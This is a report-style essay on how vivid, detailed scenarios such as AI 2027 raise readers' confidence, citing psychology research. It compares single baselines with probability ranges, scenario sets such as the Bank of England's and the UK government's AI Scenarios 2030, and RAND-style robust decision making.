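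It is hard to state a general law about how detail affects confidence. A detail adds credibility when it fits what the reader already believes about the story, and a jarring detail may reduce it. Tversky and Kahneman found that people readily doubted the description of a man who was bored by music and played jazz for a hobby. Montgomery and Nelson (2020) therefore oversimplify when they write in *The Rise of the Futurists*, a paper about AI and security planning, that the more detailed and vivid a scenario is, the more likely it will seem. Jarring details could explain why Hanson's careful deductions about ems left some readers less convinced than when they started.

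### Imagining an outcome

Authors imagine their scenarios as well as read them. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than did those who imagined Ford winning.

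Another 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ in the same way. So imagining an outcome does not shift every related estimate. In both experiments, asking students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it made no further difference.

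Derek Koehler's review of experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. Koehler argued that they do the task by temporarily assuming the possibility is true and asking how well it accounts for the evidence. Meanwhile, they frame the problem around it, interpret the evidence in light of it and search for information that bears on it. They pay less attention to the alternatives, and some of the extra confidence remains afterwards.

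Kokotajlo's year-by-year method requires treating an assumption as true for a time, and Hanson asks his readers to accept ems (brain emulations) for a whole book. Both have a good reason, since nobody can work out what follows from an assumption without supposing it for a while. But Koehler's account implies that supposing it can raise confidence in the assumption itself, even when the author has offered no new evidence for it.

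Tešić and Hahn note that later research has also consistently found that explanations raise confidence, and that people find simple explanations easier to believe. Hanson's preference for simple options may therefore make his picture more persuasive than its probability warrants.

AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, warns of this danger in a footnote to its post on testing policies with scenarios. It says authors may overestimate how likely a scenario is because they have written it in painstaking detail and can picture it more easily than scenarios they have not written. It has also published a history of its forecasts, which allows a rough check. The table gives two authors' median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match top human experts at nearly all mental work.

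| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, as the first draft began | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Lifland's median moved seven years closer to 2027 while the team was writing a story set in that year, as one would expect from Koehler's review. But he mentions other reasons for the change: time spent around people who expected AGI soon, early results from the team's timeline model, and test scores in AI research that were higher than he would have guessed. Kokotajlo's median moved a year away from 2027 over the same period, because Lifland and Jurkovic's analysis persuaded him.

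Both medians then moved to later dates within months of publication, so writing the story did not fix either man's opinion. We can't separate the effect of imagining from the effect of the news using only two people's forecasts. The experiments make some effect on authors plausible, but Carroll's students only imagined an election or a football season. A team that spends over half a year on a scenario may become much more attached to it or much more aware of its weak points.

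### Unpacking the alternatives

A scenario presents one future in detail and leaves the rest as "something else happens". Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains why this could distort judgement. In the theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A against an alternative B is

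s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Breaking a description into parts, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, usually increases its support because the parts bring to mind reasons that the general description did not. Suppose a reader gives "superhuman coders arrive by the end of 2027" a support of 4 and "they arrive later or never" a support of 6. The reader's probability for the early date is then 4/10, or 40 per cent.

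Now suppose that only the descriptions change. If the reader sees the early date broken into three routes, each with a support of 2, its total rises from 4 to 6 and its probability rises to 6/12, or 50 per cent. If the reader instead sees the later date broken into a stock market crash, a war over Taiwan, public protests and a technical obstacle, each with a support of 3, the later date's total rises from 6 to 12. The probability of the early date then falls to 4/16, or 25 per cent.

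Yitzi's rival to *AI 2027* spelled out three of those four causes of delay. On this theory, it should have made readers less confident of an early date even if they already knew about all three risks. The theory therefore gives critics a reason to write down what could go wrong instead of just saying the future is uncertain.

People seem to raise their estimates of a listed possibility even when they have no reason to take it as a hint from the experimenter. Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their own phone number, an obviously random choice, and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The average estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100 per cent. The effect was weaker when people estimated frequencies than when they judged probabilities, which fits the results from counting cases.

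Unpacking can also lower estimates if the listed examples are atypical, because people may judge the whole by those examples. For instance, people might think a late date for AI less likely if the possible causes of delay are listed as an asteroid strike, a solar storm and "anything else" than if they are told only that AI might take longer.

Philip Tetlock found the usual effect among political experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes exercises in which specialists considered possible futures for Canada and Japan. As they went through more specific versions of each future, they raised its probability without lowering the others enough to compensate, until their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. The effect was larger among "foxes", who draw on many ideas, than among "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. Foxes had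 generally been better forecasters, but their openness to other possible outcomes made it easier for them to find each new story plausible.

If an expert's probabilities add up to 1.5, dividing each by 1.5 makes them add up to 1, but it corrects them only if the expert inflated them all by the same factor. If the expert described one future in three pages and another in a sentence, dividing will leave the first too high and the second too low. Someone who reads a single baseline has no total to check, so they may never notice the mistake.

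Paul Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) gives a more favourable view. He reported experiments in which people gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with several scenarios. Most people's ranges are too narrow, so widening them is usually an improvement. Schoemaker thought planners could make good use of the conjunction fallacy, because a believable story gets people to take seriously a future they would otherwise dismiss.

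Schoemaker and Tetlock can both be right. Stories about neglected possibilities make people think those possibilities are more likely, which helps people who had underestimated them and harms people who had not. A reader in 2025 who had never considered superhuman AI before 2030 probably became better informed by taking *AI 2027* too seriously, while a reader who already expected it in 2027 needed a different story.

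### Storylines without probabilities

Energy and climate researchers have argued about whether these findings apply to their own scenarios, which often describe a few plausible futures in detailed storylines without giving probabilities. In *Improving the Way We Think About Projecting Future Energy Use and Emissions of Carbon Dioxide* (2008), Granger Morgan and David Keith criticized this practice, arguing that such storylines are meant to widen people's sense of what could happen but are more likely to narrow it. As a storyline gains detail, it seems more probable, and readers find it harder to think of other ways the same outcome could come about. For example, high emissions in 2100 might come from rapid growth fuelled by coal, but also from slower growth with inefficient technology. A planner who has read only the first story may worry less about high emissions when coal use falls, even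 though the second path is still possible.

Morgan and Keith also noted that long-range energy projections had been systematically overconfident. That is a good reason to widen the ranges, but it is weaker evidence against storylines, because forecasters can also get far too narrow a range from a trend line or an economic model without any storyline.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the climate panel's 2000 scenarios, had already defended leaving probabilities out. They argued in *Nature* in 2001 that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated measurements, while future emissions depend on social choices that nobody can sample that way, so a precise number would suggest knowledge that the researchers did not have. This describes deep uncertainty fairly, but it doesn't answer Morgan and Keith's point that readers form their own impression of how likely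 a storyline is whether or not its author supplies a number, as many did with RCP8.5. Montgomery and Nelson make the same point about security planning, where decision-makers still treat some scenarios as likelier than others when planners leave out probabilities.

### The year in the title

The title of *AI 2027* also invited misreading because it contained a date. Kokotajlo and colleagues warned readers that the task was impossible and compared it to predicting how a third world war would go if it started in 2027. Their median dates were later than 2027, but readers could find them only outside the story.

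The note they added in November 2025 did not end the confusion. In January 2026, AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* about how the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and other outlets had covered its new forecasting model. Some articles implied that the team had been confident of 2027. Several also compared the team's old *modal* year with a new forecast based on medians, treating the difference between two statistics as a change of mind.

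That mistake is larger for Lifland's forecast than for Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a delay of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of the year. Measured from the middle of 2027, the delay looks like three and a half years. Lifland's median had moved from 2031 to the start of 2035, a delay of about three and a half years that looks like seven and a half when measured from the middle of 2027. Some articles also attributed the model's default output to Kokotajlo, though the default settings were Lifland's and were labeled as his on the website.

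AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It also changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default.

These articles are good evidence that journalists misunderstood the forecast, but only weak evidence that its detail misled them, because a one-page forecast with "2027" in its title might have produced the same headlines. To test the effect of detail, someone would have to give some readers the full story and others a short summary with the same date, then ask both groups how likely the authors thought the scenario was.

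### Marcus's criticism

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, thought the way AI 2027 was written misled people. He had read part of a draft and found it vivid and fun, but he thought it relied on narrative technique where it should have relied on forecasting. He compared the effect to the Linda problem. The story gives its AI systems ever greater abilities without explaining how anyone builds them. He thought it turns to politics where a reader might ask for that explanation, so people learn about Agent-3 because the President has seen it in a briefing.

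Marcus also contrasted the story with its appendix. A graph there showed that all the forecasters allowed for superhuman coding to come much later, possibly after 2050, and only one gave it even a 50 per cent chance by 2027. He wrote that this uncertainty never comes through in the story. This is his best point, because a careful reader could find the probabilities, but the vivid part of the work contained only one of the dates.

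His own probabilities are much less convincing. He supposed that the story needed eight independent developments, gave each a 5 per cent chance and multiplied the chances to get about 4 in 100 billion. If each had an even chance once the earlier ones had happened, the answer would be 1 in 256, about a hundred million times higher. He called his figures generous, but gave no argument for 5 per cent or for independence. Elsewhere he says that one late development would push back the whole timeline, but that would delay the story rather than prevent it.

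Marcus expected AI agents that help with AI research to remain demonstrations for years. By October 2026 METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Marcus was right about how stories persuade people, but wrong about how fast the technology would move. Readers can recognise that a scenario is vivid and still not know whether its probability is 1 per cent or 50.

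Marcus also thought *AI 2027* was harming the cause its authors cared about. He argued that stories in which superhuman AI is imminent help AI companies raise money, and that stories about a race with China give more power to people in both countries who want to race. Both effects are possible, but Marcus gave no example of an investor or official who acted differently because of the scenario. He could point out that the American vice president, JD Vance, said he had read it, and that by the team's own count almost a million people visited the website within weeks. But this doesn't show that the scenario influenced its readers, and the poll the team used to track public concern about AI showed no change by August 2026.

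Montgomery and Nelson collect older examples of stories that affected policy. *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, and a Pentagon briefing on the subject both contributed to Ronald Reagan's determination to reduce nuclear dangers. Bill Clinton increased spending on defence against biological weapons after reading *The Cobra Event*, a thriller with a biologically implausible premise. According to the researcher Nancy Kanwisher, 90 per cent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, which was very unlikely. Montgomery and Nelson argue that planning for such an attack encouraged keeping weapons ready to launch at once, which made an accidental war more likely.

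The last example is the most worrying for anyone who writes about an AI race, because the response to an unlikely scenario may have made a different disaster more probable. But these are selected anecdotes. Reagan already had religious reasons to fear a nuclear war, and nobody knows what Clinton would have spent on biodefence if he had read something else. Spending more may also have been a good decision, even if a bad novel prompted it.

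### The costs that the authors concede

AI Futures Project accepts several of these objections in its defence of scenarios, including that people get caught up in specifics. An author can't easily write that the United States takes over its AI companies "with 38% probability", so a story states a guess with the same grammatical certainty as a near-certain event. It also doesn't show which claims many others depend on. As a result, readers can get caught up in one detail, as they did under Kokotajlo's 2021 story when they argued about taking Mercury apart.

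The organisation recommends footnotes, expandable boxes and supplements, and *AI 2027* had all three. They help readers who want to check a claim, as titotal did, but they did not prevent the confusion between modes and medians. They also make a long document longer, which adds to another conceded drawback, that a busy policymaker can scan a list of principles much faster than a story.

It also concedes that writing a scenario can produce "illusory confidence". An author who has made some parts concrete may feel surer of the whole while still being confused about the parts the story leaves vague. AI Futures Project replies that abstract arguments leave people even more confused, and that outside reviewers can find what the author missed. The experiments support the worry more directly than the reply, because they show that imagining and explaining raise confidence. The claim that scenarios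 reduce confusion more than abstract arguments rests on the team's experience.

AI Futures Project considers anchoring, or staying too close to one starting picture, perhaps the biggest cost of using a detailed scenario. Montgomery and Nelson think anchoring is more likely when planners rely on a single scenario. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the team wrote *AI 2027* because it did not think there were good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through. A reader who found *AI 2027* persuasive therefore had few similar scenarios to compare it with. AI Futures Project suggests favouring policies that would also work in other plausible worlds and writing more scenarios with different starting conditions. More scenarios may not be enough, because Montgomery and Nelson warn that decision-makers who receive several often anchor on one anyway.

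## Ranges, scenario sets and robust tests as alternatives

People who distrust a single detailed baseline can describe the same future in other ways. Suppose a finance minister wants to know what wages will be ten years after machines can do most work. Most of her government's revenue comes from taxes on wages, and she is deciding whether to start a public fund that buys shares in AI companies. Her advisers could answer in four forms (the answers are invented).

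| Form | Answer | What she learns | What she can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability range | There is an 80 per cent chance that the typical wage will be between 40 and 250 per cent of today's | How likely her revenue is to collapse | Why wages would fall, and what might stop them |
| Single baseline | Wages fall to about the cost of running a machine, because anyone can copy a trained AI worker | A cause that she might be able to act on | How likely this is |
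| Scenario set | Wages rise in two stories and fall in three | That similar technology can lead to very different wages | How likely each story is, and what lies between them |
| Robust test | Without the fund, her budget fails in most computed futures where wages fall by a third | The conditions in which each plan fails | Anything the model leaves out |

### What a calibrated range is good for

Suppose the fund costs £20 billion whatever happens, and is worth £100 billion if wages halve and nothing if they don't. She should start it if the chance of wages halving is above 20 per cent. She can use a forecaster's full range of probabilities to work out whether it is, which she can't do with a story about falling wages, however good. If the forecaster has a good record on similar questions, she has some reason to trust the answer.

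A range can also mislead the minister. A forecaster who expects wages either to halve or to double, with nothing in between, could give the same range as one who expects them to stay about where they are. The minister would want a different plan in each case.

A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI, tested how well people can give such ranges one year ahead. It asked 421 people to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025, and some also gave ranges that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the true value. The respondents were mostly followers of the site, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

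| Question | Value given at the start | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
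| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73.0% |

The median forecasts for research problems and mathematics were almost exact. Epoch AI was most struck by the miss on revenue, which came out at nearly twice the forecast. This was partly because forecasters started from an outdated figure, when the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many people also expected revenue to only double or triple in a year, and it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

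Averaged over the seven questions, 77 per cent of the ranges contained the result, but this is weaker evidence of excellent calibration than it appears. The 906 usable ranges were for only seven results, and people who reason alike make the same errors, as they did on revenue. On each question, fewer than 40 per cent of those who answered gave a usable range. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3 per cent after publishing its analysis, so the share of ranges that contained it may be out of date.

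Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave only a 30 per cent chance that the rating for biological, chemical and similar threats would rise from medium to high, which it did. A question about persuasion ended without an answer because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework. The minister's question could easily end without an answer too, since people may never agree on the date when machines became able to do "most work".

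Two people can also agree on every benchmark score and disagree completely about wages. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. A crucial difference is how much each thinks benchmark scores reveal about progress towards AI that can do everything. If the minister saw only their ranges for the scores, she would not see the disagreement that mattered most to her.

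### The Bank of England and its fan charts

The Bank of England used to publish its ranges as fan charts, in which bands of probability spread out around the most likely path for inflation. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the American central bank, advised dropping them. He had no great objection to basing the bands initially on the Bank's past forecasting errors. But the committee that sets interest rates then changed their width and tilt by judgement, with little or no explicit basis in data, which he thought gave a false sense of precision. The charts for different quantities were also not properly connected. More uncertainty about inflation should affect the chart for unemployment, but working out how would take hundreds of simulations. The public also paid the charts little attention.

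Bernanke wanted the Bank to keep its central forecast, give it less prominence, and publish a few alternative scenarios beside it. A single forecast doesn't show why the committee preferred one interest rate to another, because it doesn't compare the two. The Bank's forecast also depended on assumptions that the committee did not choose. In August 2022 the Bank forecast high inflation and a long recession, having assumed, though hardly anyone expected it, that the government would do nothing about household energy bills.

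The Bank accepted all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations, according to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*. By early 2026 it had added a section on risks and scenarios to its quarterly report and published the first in a new series of reports evaluating its past forecasts. Then a war in the Middle East made energy prices extremely hard to predict. In April 2026 the Bank went further than Bernanke had advised and published three scenarios with no central forecast.

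Alan Taylor, a member of the committee, objected in *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026) that the scenarios varied at the same time both the path of energy prices and how strongly wages and other prices responded to it. Three settings for each gave nine combinations, but the Bank had published only the three in which both got worse together, so readers could not tell how much of the extra inflation came from each. When Taylor plotted the other six, energy prices accounted for most of the differences in the first year, and the response of wages and other prices mattered mainly in the second and third.

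He also showed the forecast that the Bank would normally have published, which lay between the mildest scenario and the middle one. Charles Goodhart, a former member of the committee, had warned that when there is an odd number of scenarios, people tend to assume the middle one is the central one. Anyone who assumed this in April would have expected more inflation than the usual forecast implied.

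Taylor argued that a central forecast exists even when it is not published, because every scenario deviates from something. This is true of scenarios produced by one model with different inputs, but less clearly true of scenarios that a team builds by combining extremes, which need no centre. Taylor's colleague Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, complained that scenarios encouraged each member to focus on a personal view, which made it harder to reach a collective one (Cyprus Mail's *Bank of England economist critiques new forecasting strategy* (2026)).

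The central projection was back by July. In November, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) added two scenarios, one in which energy prices jump again and one in which demand weakens. The Bank also calculated the interest rates that several simple rules would give in all three cases. The rules gave much higher rates in the energy scenario than in the central projection. In the weak-demand scenario, they gave about the same rates as in the central projection at first and lower rates later. A committee member who is unsure whether demand will weaken can therefore see that it makes little difference to the next few decisions.

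This is a baseline with variations, much like Kahn and Wiener's in 1967. The Bank has the great advantage of looking only three years ahead and getting new inflation figures every month.

### Five futures in place of one

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, presents five scenarios and treats none of them as the baseline. It starts from six "critical uncertainties": how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many workers it displaces, and how far countries cooperate. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty.

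The version the office developed in 2023 had five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. The team discarded the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 version keeps this method but makes labour displacement a separate uncertainty, because the earlier version had not separated how widely people use AI from how it affects their jobs.

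| Scenario | Capability | Displacement | Jobs and pay in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | Few people lose their jobs, but those who change career often take large pay cuts |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | Exposed industries lay off many junior staff, who generally find other work, often for much less |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 2 | Unemployment is stable and real wages grow as they did in the 2000s |
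| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | Unemployment reaches recession levels, and only half of displaced workers find new jobs |
| Take-Off | 5 | 5 | Unemployment is even higher, although the economy grows rapidly |

The minister should look most closely at the third and fourth rows. AI is equally capable in both and can do most of what a remote worker can, but wages move in opposite directions. Laws, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks in Augmented Growth, but not in Transformation Economy. A single baseline would have shown her only one of these outcomes, and a range would have covered both without showing why they differ.

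The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built its 2025 scenario set in a similar way but handled jobs differently. It listed 25 factors and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. It cut job loss because it judged that this largely follows from how autonomous AI systems are. The two sets therefore rest on different assumptions about the minister's question. If the think tank is right, the AI in Augmented Growth would probably displace more workers than it does in that scenario.

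Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The team discarded those it thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types. After comments from 20 experts, it settled on five scenarios with alternative endings.

Neither set comes with probabilities. The Government Office for Science treats probabilities as outside its scope. The Centre for Future Generations considered adding them, but wanted readers to think instead about each future and the decisions that lead to it. Yet its team could not have cut 512 combinations to ten without judging what was likely. For example, it ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research as unrealistic, in effect giving it a probability near zero. It also left out the case in which anyone can download powerful AI models and nobody misuses them on a large scale,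 "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more for policy. The number of scenarios that contain misuse therefore reflects the team's priorities and can't be used to estimate how likely misuse is.

A set of scenarios prevents the worst misreading of a single baseline, because nobody can mistake five conflicting stories for one prediction. But most of the other problems remain. Each story still makes many claims that are very unlikely to all be true, and the chance that any of the five is entirely right is also tiny. Montgomery and Nelson warn that several scenarios about the same question can even make it harder to judge which is more likely.

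There are also gaps between the scenarios. In every Government Office for Science scenario where capability scores 3 or more, adoption scores at least 4. The office acknowledges that very capable AI might spread slowly because of legal, cultural or other barriers, and that fewer people would then lose their jobs, but none of its five scenarios shows this. The fastest scenario, Take-Off, has AI overtaking experts at virtually all mental work from 2029. A department that had tested its policy against all five would therefore not have tested it against AI that could do all white-collar work before 2028, to which the AI Futures Project gave roughly even odds five months after the scenarios were published.

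The stories are also harder to correct than *AI 2027*, because they contain fewer numbers. Unemployment at "recession-era levels", for example, could mean about 8 per cent, as in Britain after the financial crisis, or nearly 12 per cent, as in the 1980s. The office wants departments to use the set as a "common baseline" and to work out what each future would mean for their own field. That would supply much of the missing detail and make departments' plans easier to compare, but the plans would also share the same gaps.

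### Running a plan through thousands of futures

Robust decision making, which Lempert and his colleagues developed at RAND, starts from a plan instead of a picture of the future. An analyst using it goes through roughly these steps:

1. Agree with the people who have to decide on what would count as failure, which plans they are considering, and what they are uncertain about.
2. Build a computer model that calculates how any of the plans would turn out for any combination of the uncertain quantities.
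3. Run the current plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations, without saying how likely each one is.
4. Search the runs in which the plan failed for a few conditions that most of them share.
5. Change the plan to cope with those conditions, run it again, and compare what each version costs.

David Groves and colleagues at RAND applied this to the Colorado River, which supplies water to seven American states and Mexico. *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* (2013) describes how they tested the existing rules for managing the river in 23,508 futures running to 2060. They combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow, drawn from gauges, tree rings and climate models, with six projections of demand and two assumptions about how officials would operate the reservoirs.

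One sign of failure was Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, dropping below 1,000 feet above sea level. Failures were concentrated in futures where the river's flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long run (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres) and less than 13 million in the driest eight years. Fifteen million was about the average for the previous century, so the lower part of the river was in danger even if the future merely resembled the drier end of the historical record. The states upstream had more margin and were in trouble when the long-run average fell below 13.8 million and the driest eight years averaged less than 11.2 million.

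The team then tested packages of measures, such as saving water in cities and on farms, which managers would introduce when flows and lake levels reached warning levels. The packages reduced the number of failures but did not eliminate them. None of these findings required agreement on the probability of a drought. People who disagreed about whether to trust the climate models could accept the same thresholds and then argue about whether the flow would fall that low.

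The minister could decide whether to start her fund in the same way. She knows that it is worth starting if wages have more than a 20 per cent chance of halving. She can ask whether any of her advisers is confident that the probability is below 20 per cent, instead of asking them for the exact figure. That question is usually easier, and people who disagree about the exact figure may still give the same answer.

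She would have much more trouble with the second step. Water that enters a river has to leave it, evaporate or stay in a reservoir, and engineers have measured the Colorado for a century. Nobody knows the corresponding rules for wages in an economy where machines can do most work. In one plausible model, machines can do every job for $2 an hour, so employers won't pay a person much more than that for the same work. In another, a tenth of tasks still need a person, and pay for those tasks rises steeply as everything else becomes cheap. An analyst could run each model 10,000 times with different growth rates, but the 20,000 resulting futures would still contain only two ideas about how wages work. If wages turn out to depend on something else, such as a law that reserves certain jobs for people, none of the runs will include it.

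*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, by Lempert and colleagues, runs into the same difficulty. It uses a small model of population, economic growth and pollution to cover a century, and that model cannot represent workers who can be copied. Analysts can add more models, but only ones that someone has thought of. Working out one strange future in detail, as Hanson did, is one way to find out which relationships are missing.

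### Combining the forms

In *A Better Crystal Ball* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020), J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining scenarios with forecasts. Planners write several scenarios and, for each, a cluster of questions about smaller, earlier events that would suggest the world is heading toward it. Forecasters assign probabilities to these events and update them over time. This addresses the complaint that a scenario set gives no idea of the odds. It also avoids asking people to judge the probability of a vivid story, a task Tetlock had found that even experts do badly.

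Suppose for simplicity that either Augmented Growth or Transformation Economy must happen. One question might be whether unemployment among recent British graduates will pass 15 per cent by the end of 2028. Say the chance of this is 60 per cent if the country is heading for Transformation Economy and 20 per cent if it is heading for Augmented Growth. If good forecasters put the overall chance at 50 per cent, the probability *p* that this implies for Transformation Economy is given by

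0.6p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.5,

which makes *p* 75 per cent. If unemployment then does pass 15 per cent, *p* rises to 0.75 × 0.6 / 0.5, or 90 per cent. The minister gets an estimate years before either scenario would be complete, and she can see it change. She needs a cluster of questions because an ordinary recession could also put graduates out of work. But a recession might affect several of the other questions too, so ten questions may contain much less than ten questions' worth of evidence.

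The questions also have to distinguish between the scenarios. The 2025 survey was close to a cluster for *AI 2027*, since Epoch AI describes it as tracking something like that scenario's view of the world. But people who expected machines to surpass all human workers by 2030 forecast the test scores about as accurately as people who expected it later, so a year of scores, even when forecast accurately, did little to show which group was right about the date.

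A writer presenting a single baseline could borrow from this without writing more scenarios, by attaching probabilities to the main claims. That would answer the objection that guesses and near-certainties sound equally confident in a story. Each claim needs two probabilities, one assuming the scenario's premise and one overall. With the invented figures from the start of the report, a line about subsistence wages would carry "80 per cent if ems come first, 20 per cent overall", which would make the two hard to confuse. Over many claims, readers could also check the writer's calibration. The probabilities would not show how likely the whole story was, because that depends on how the claims are connected.

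Marking the claims that others depend on would help readers see how the claims are connected. A reader of *The Age of Em* who shares Caplan's view of which people would be copied, and of how the copies' owners would treat them, could then see which chapters to discount. Adding the marks takes little effort, but authors can mark only the assumptions they have noticed. Caplan's complaint was that Hanson had not noticed his, so critics may be better placed to mark them.

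Baselines by different authors are the best way to counter anchoring and the influence of one author's tastes, provided the authors really do think differently. The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios are less independent of *AI 2027* than they look, because the Centre took ideas from Kokotajlo's 2021 story and had both Kokotajlo and Lifland among its 20 experts. Baselines are also hard to compare if one author writes about wages and another about war. Having every author give probabilities for the same twenty dated questions would make the comparison much easier and take only an afternoon.
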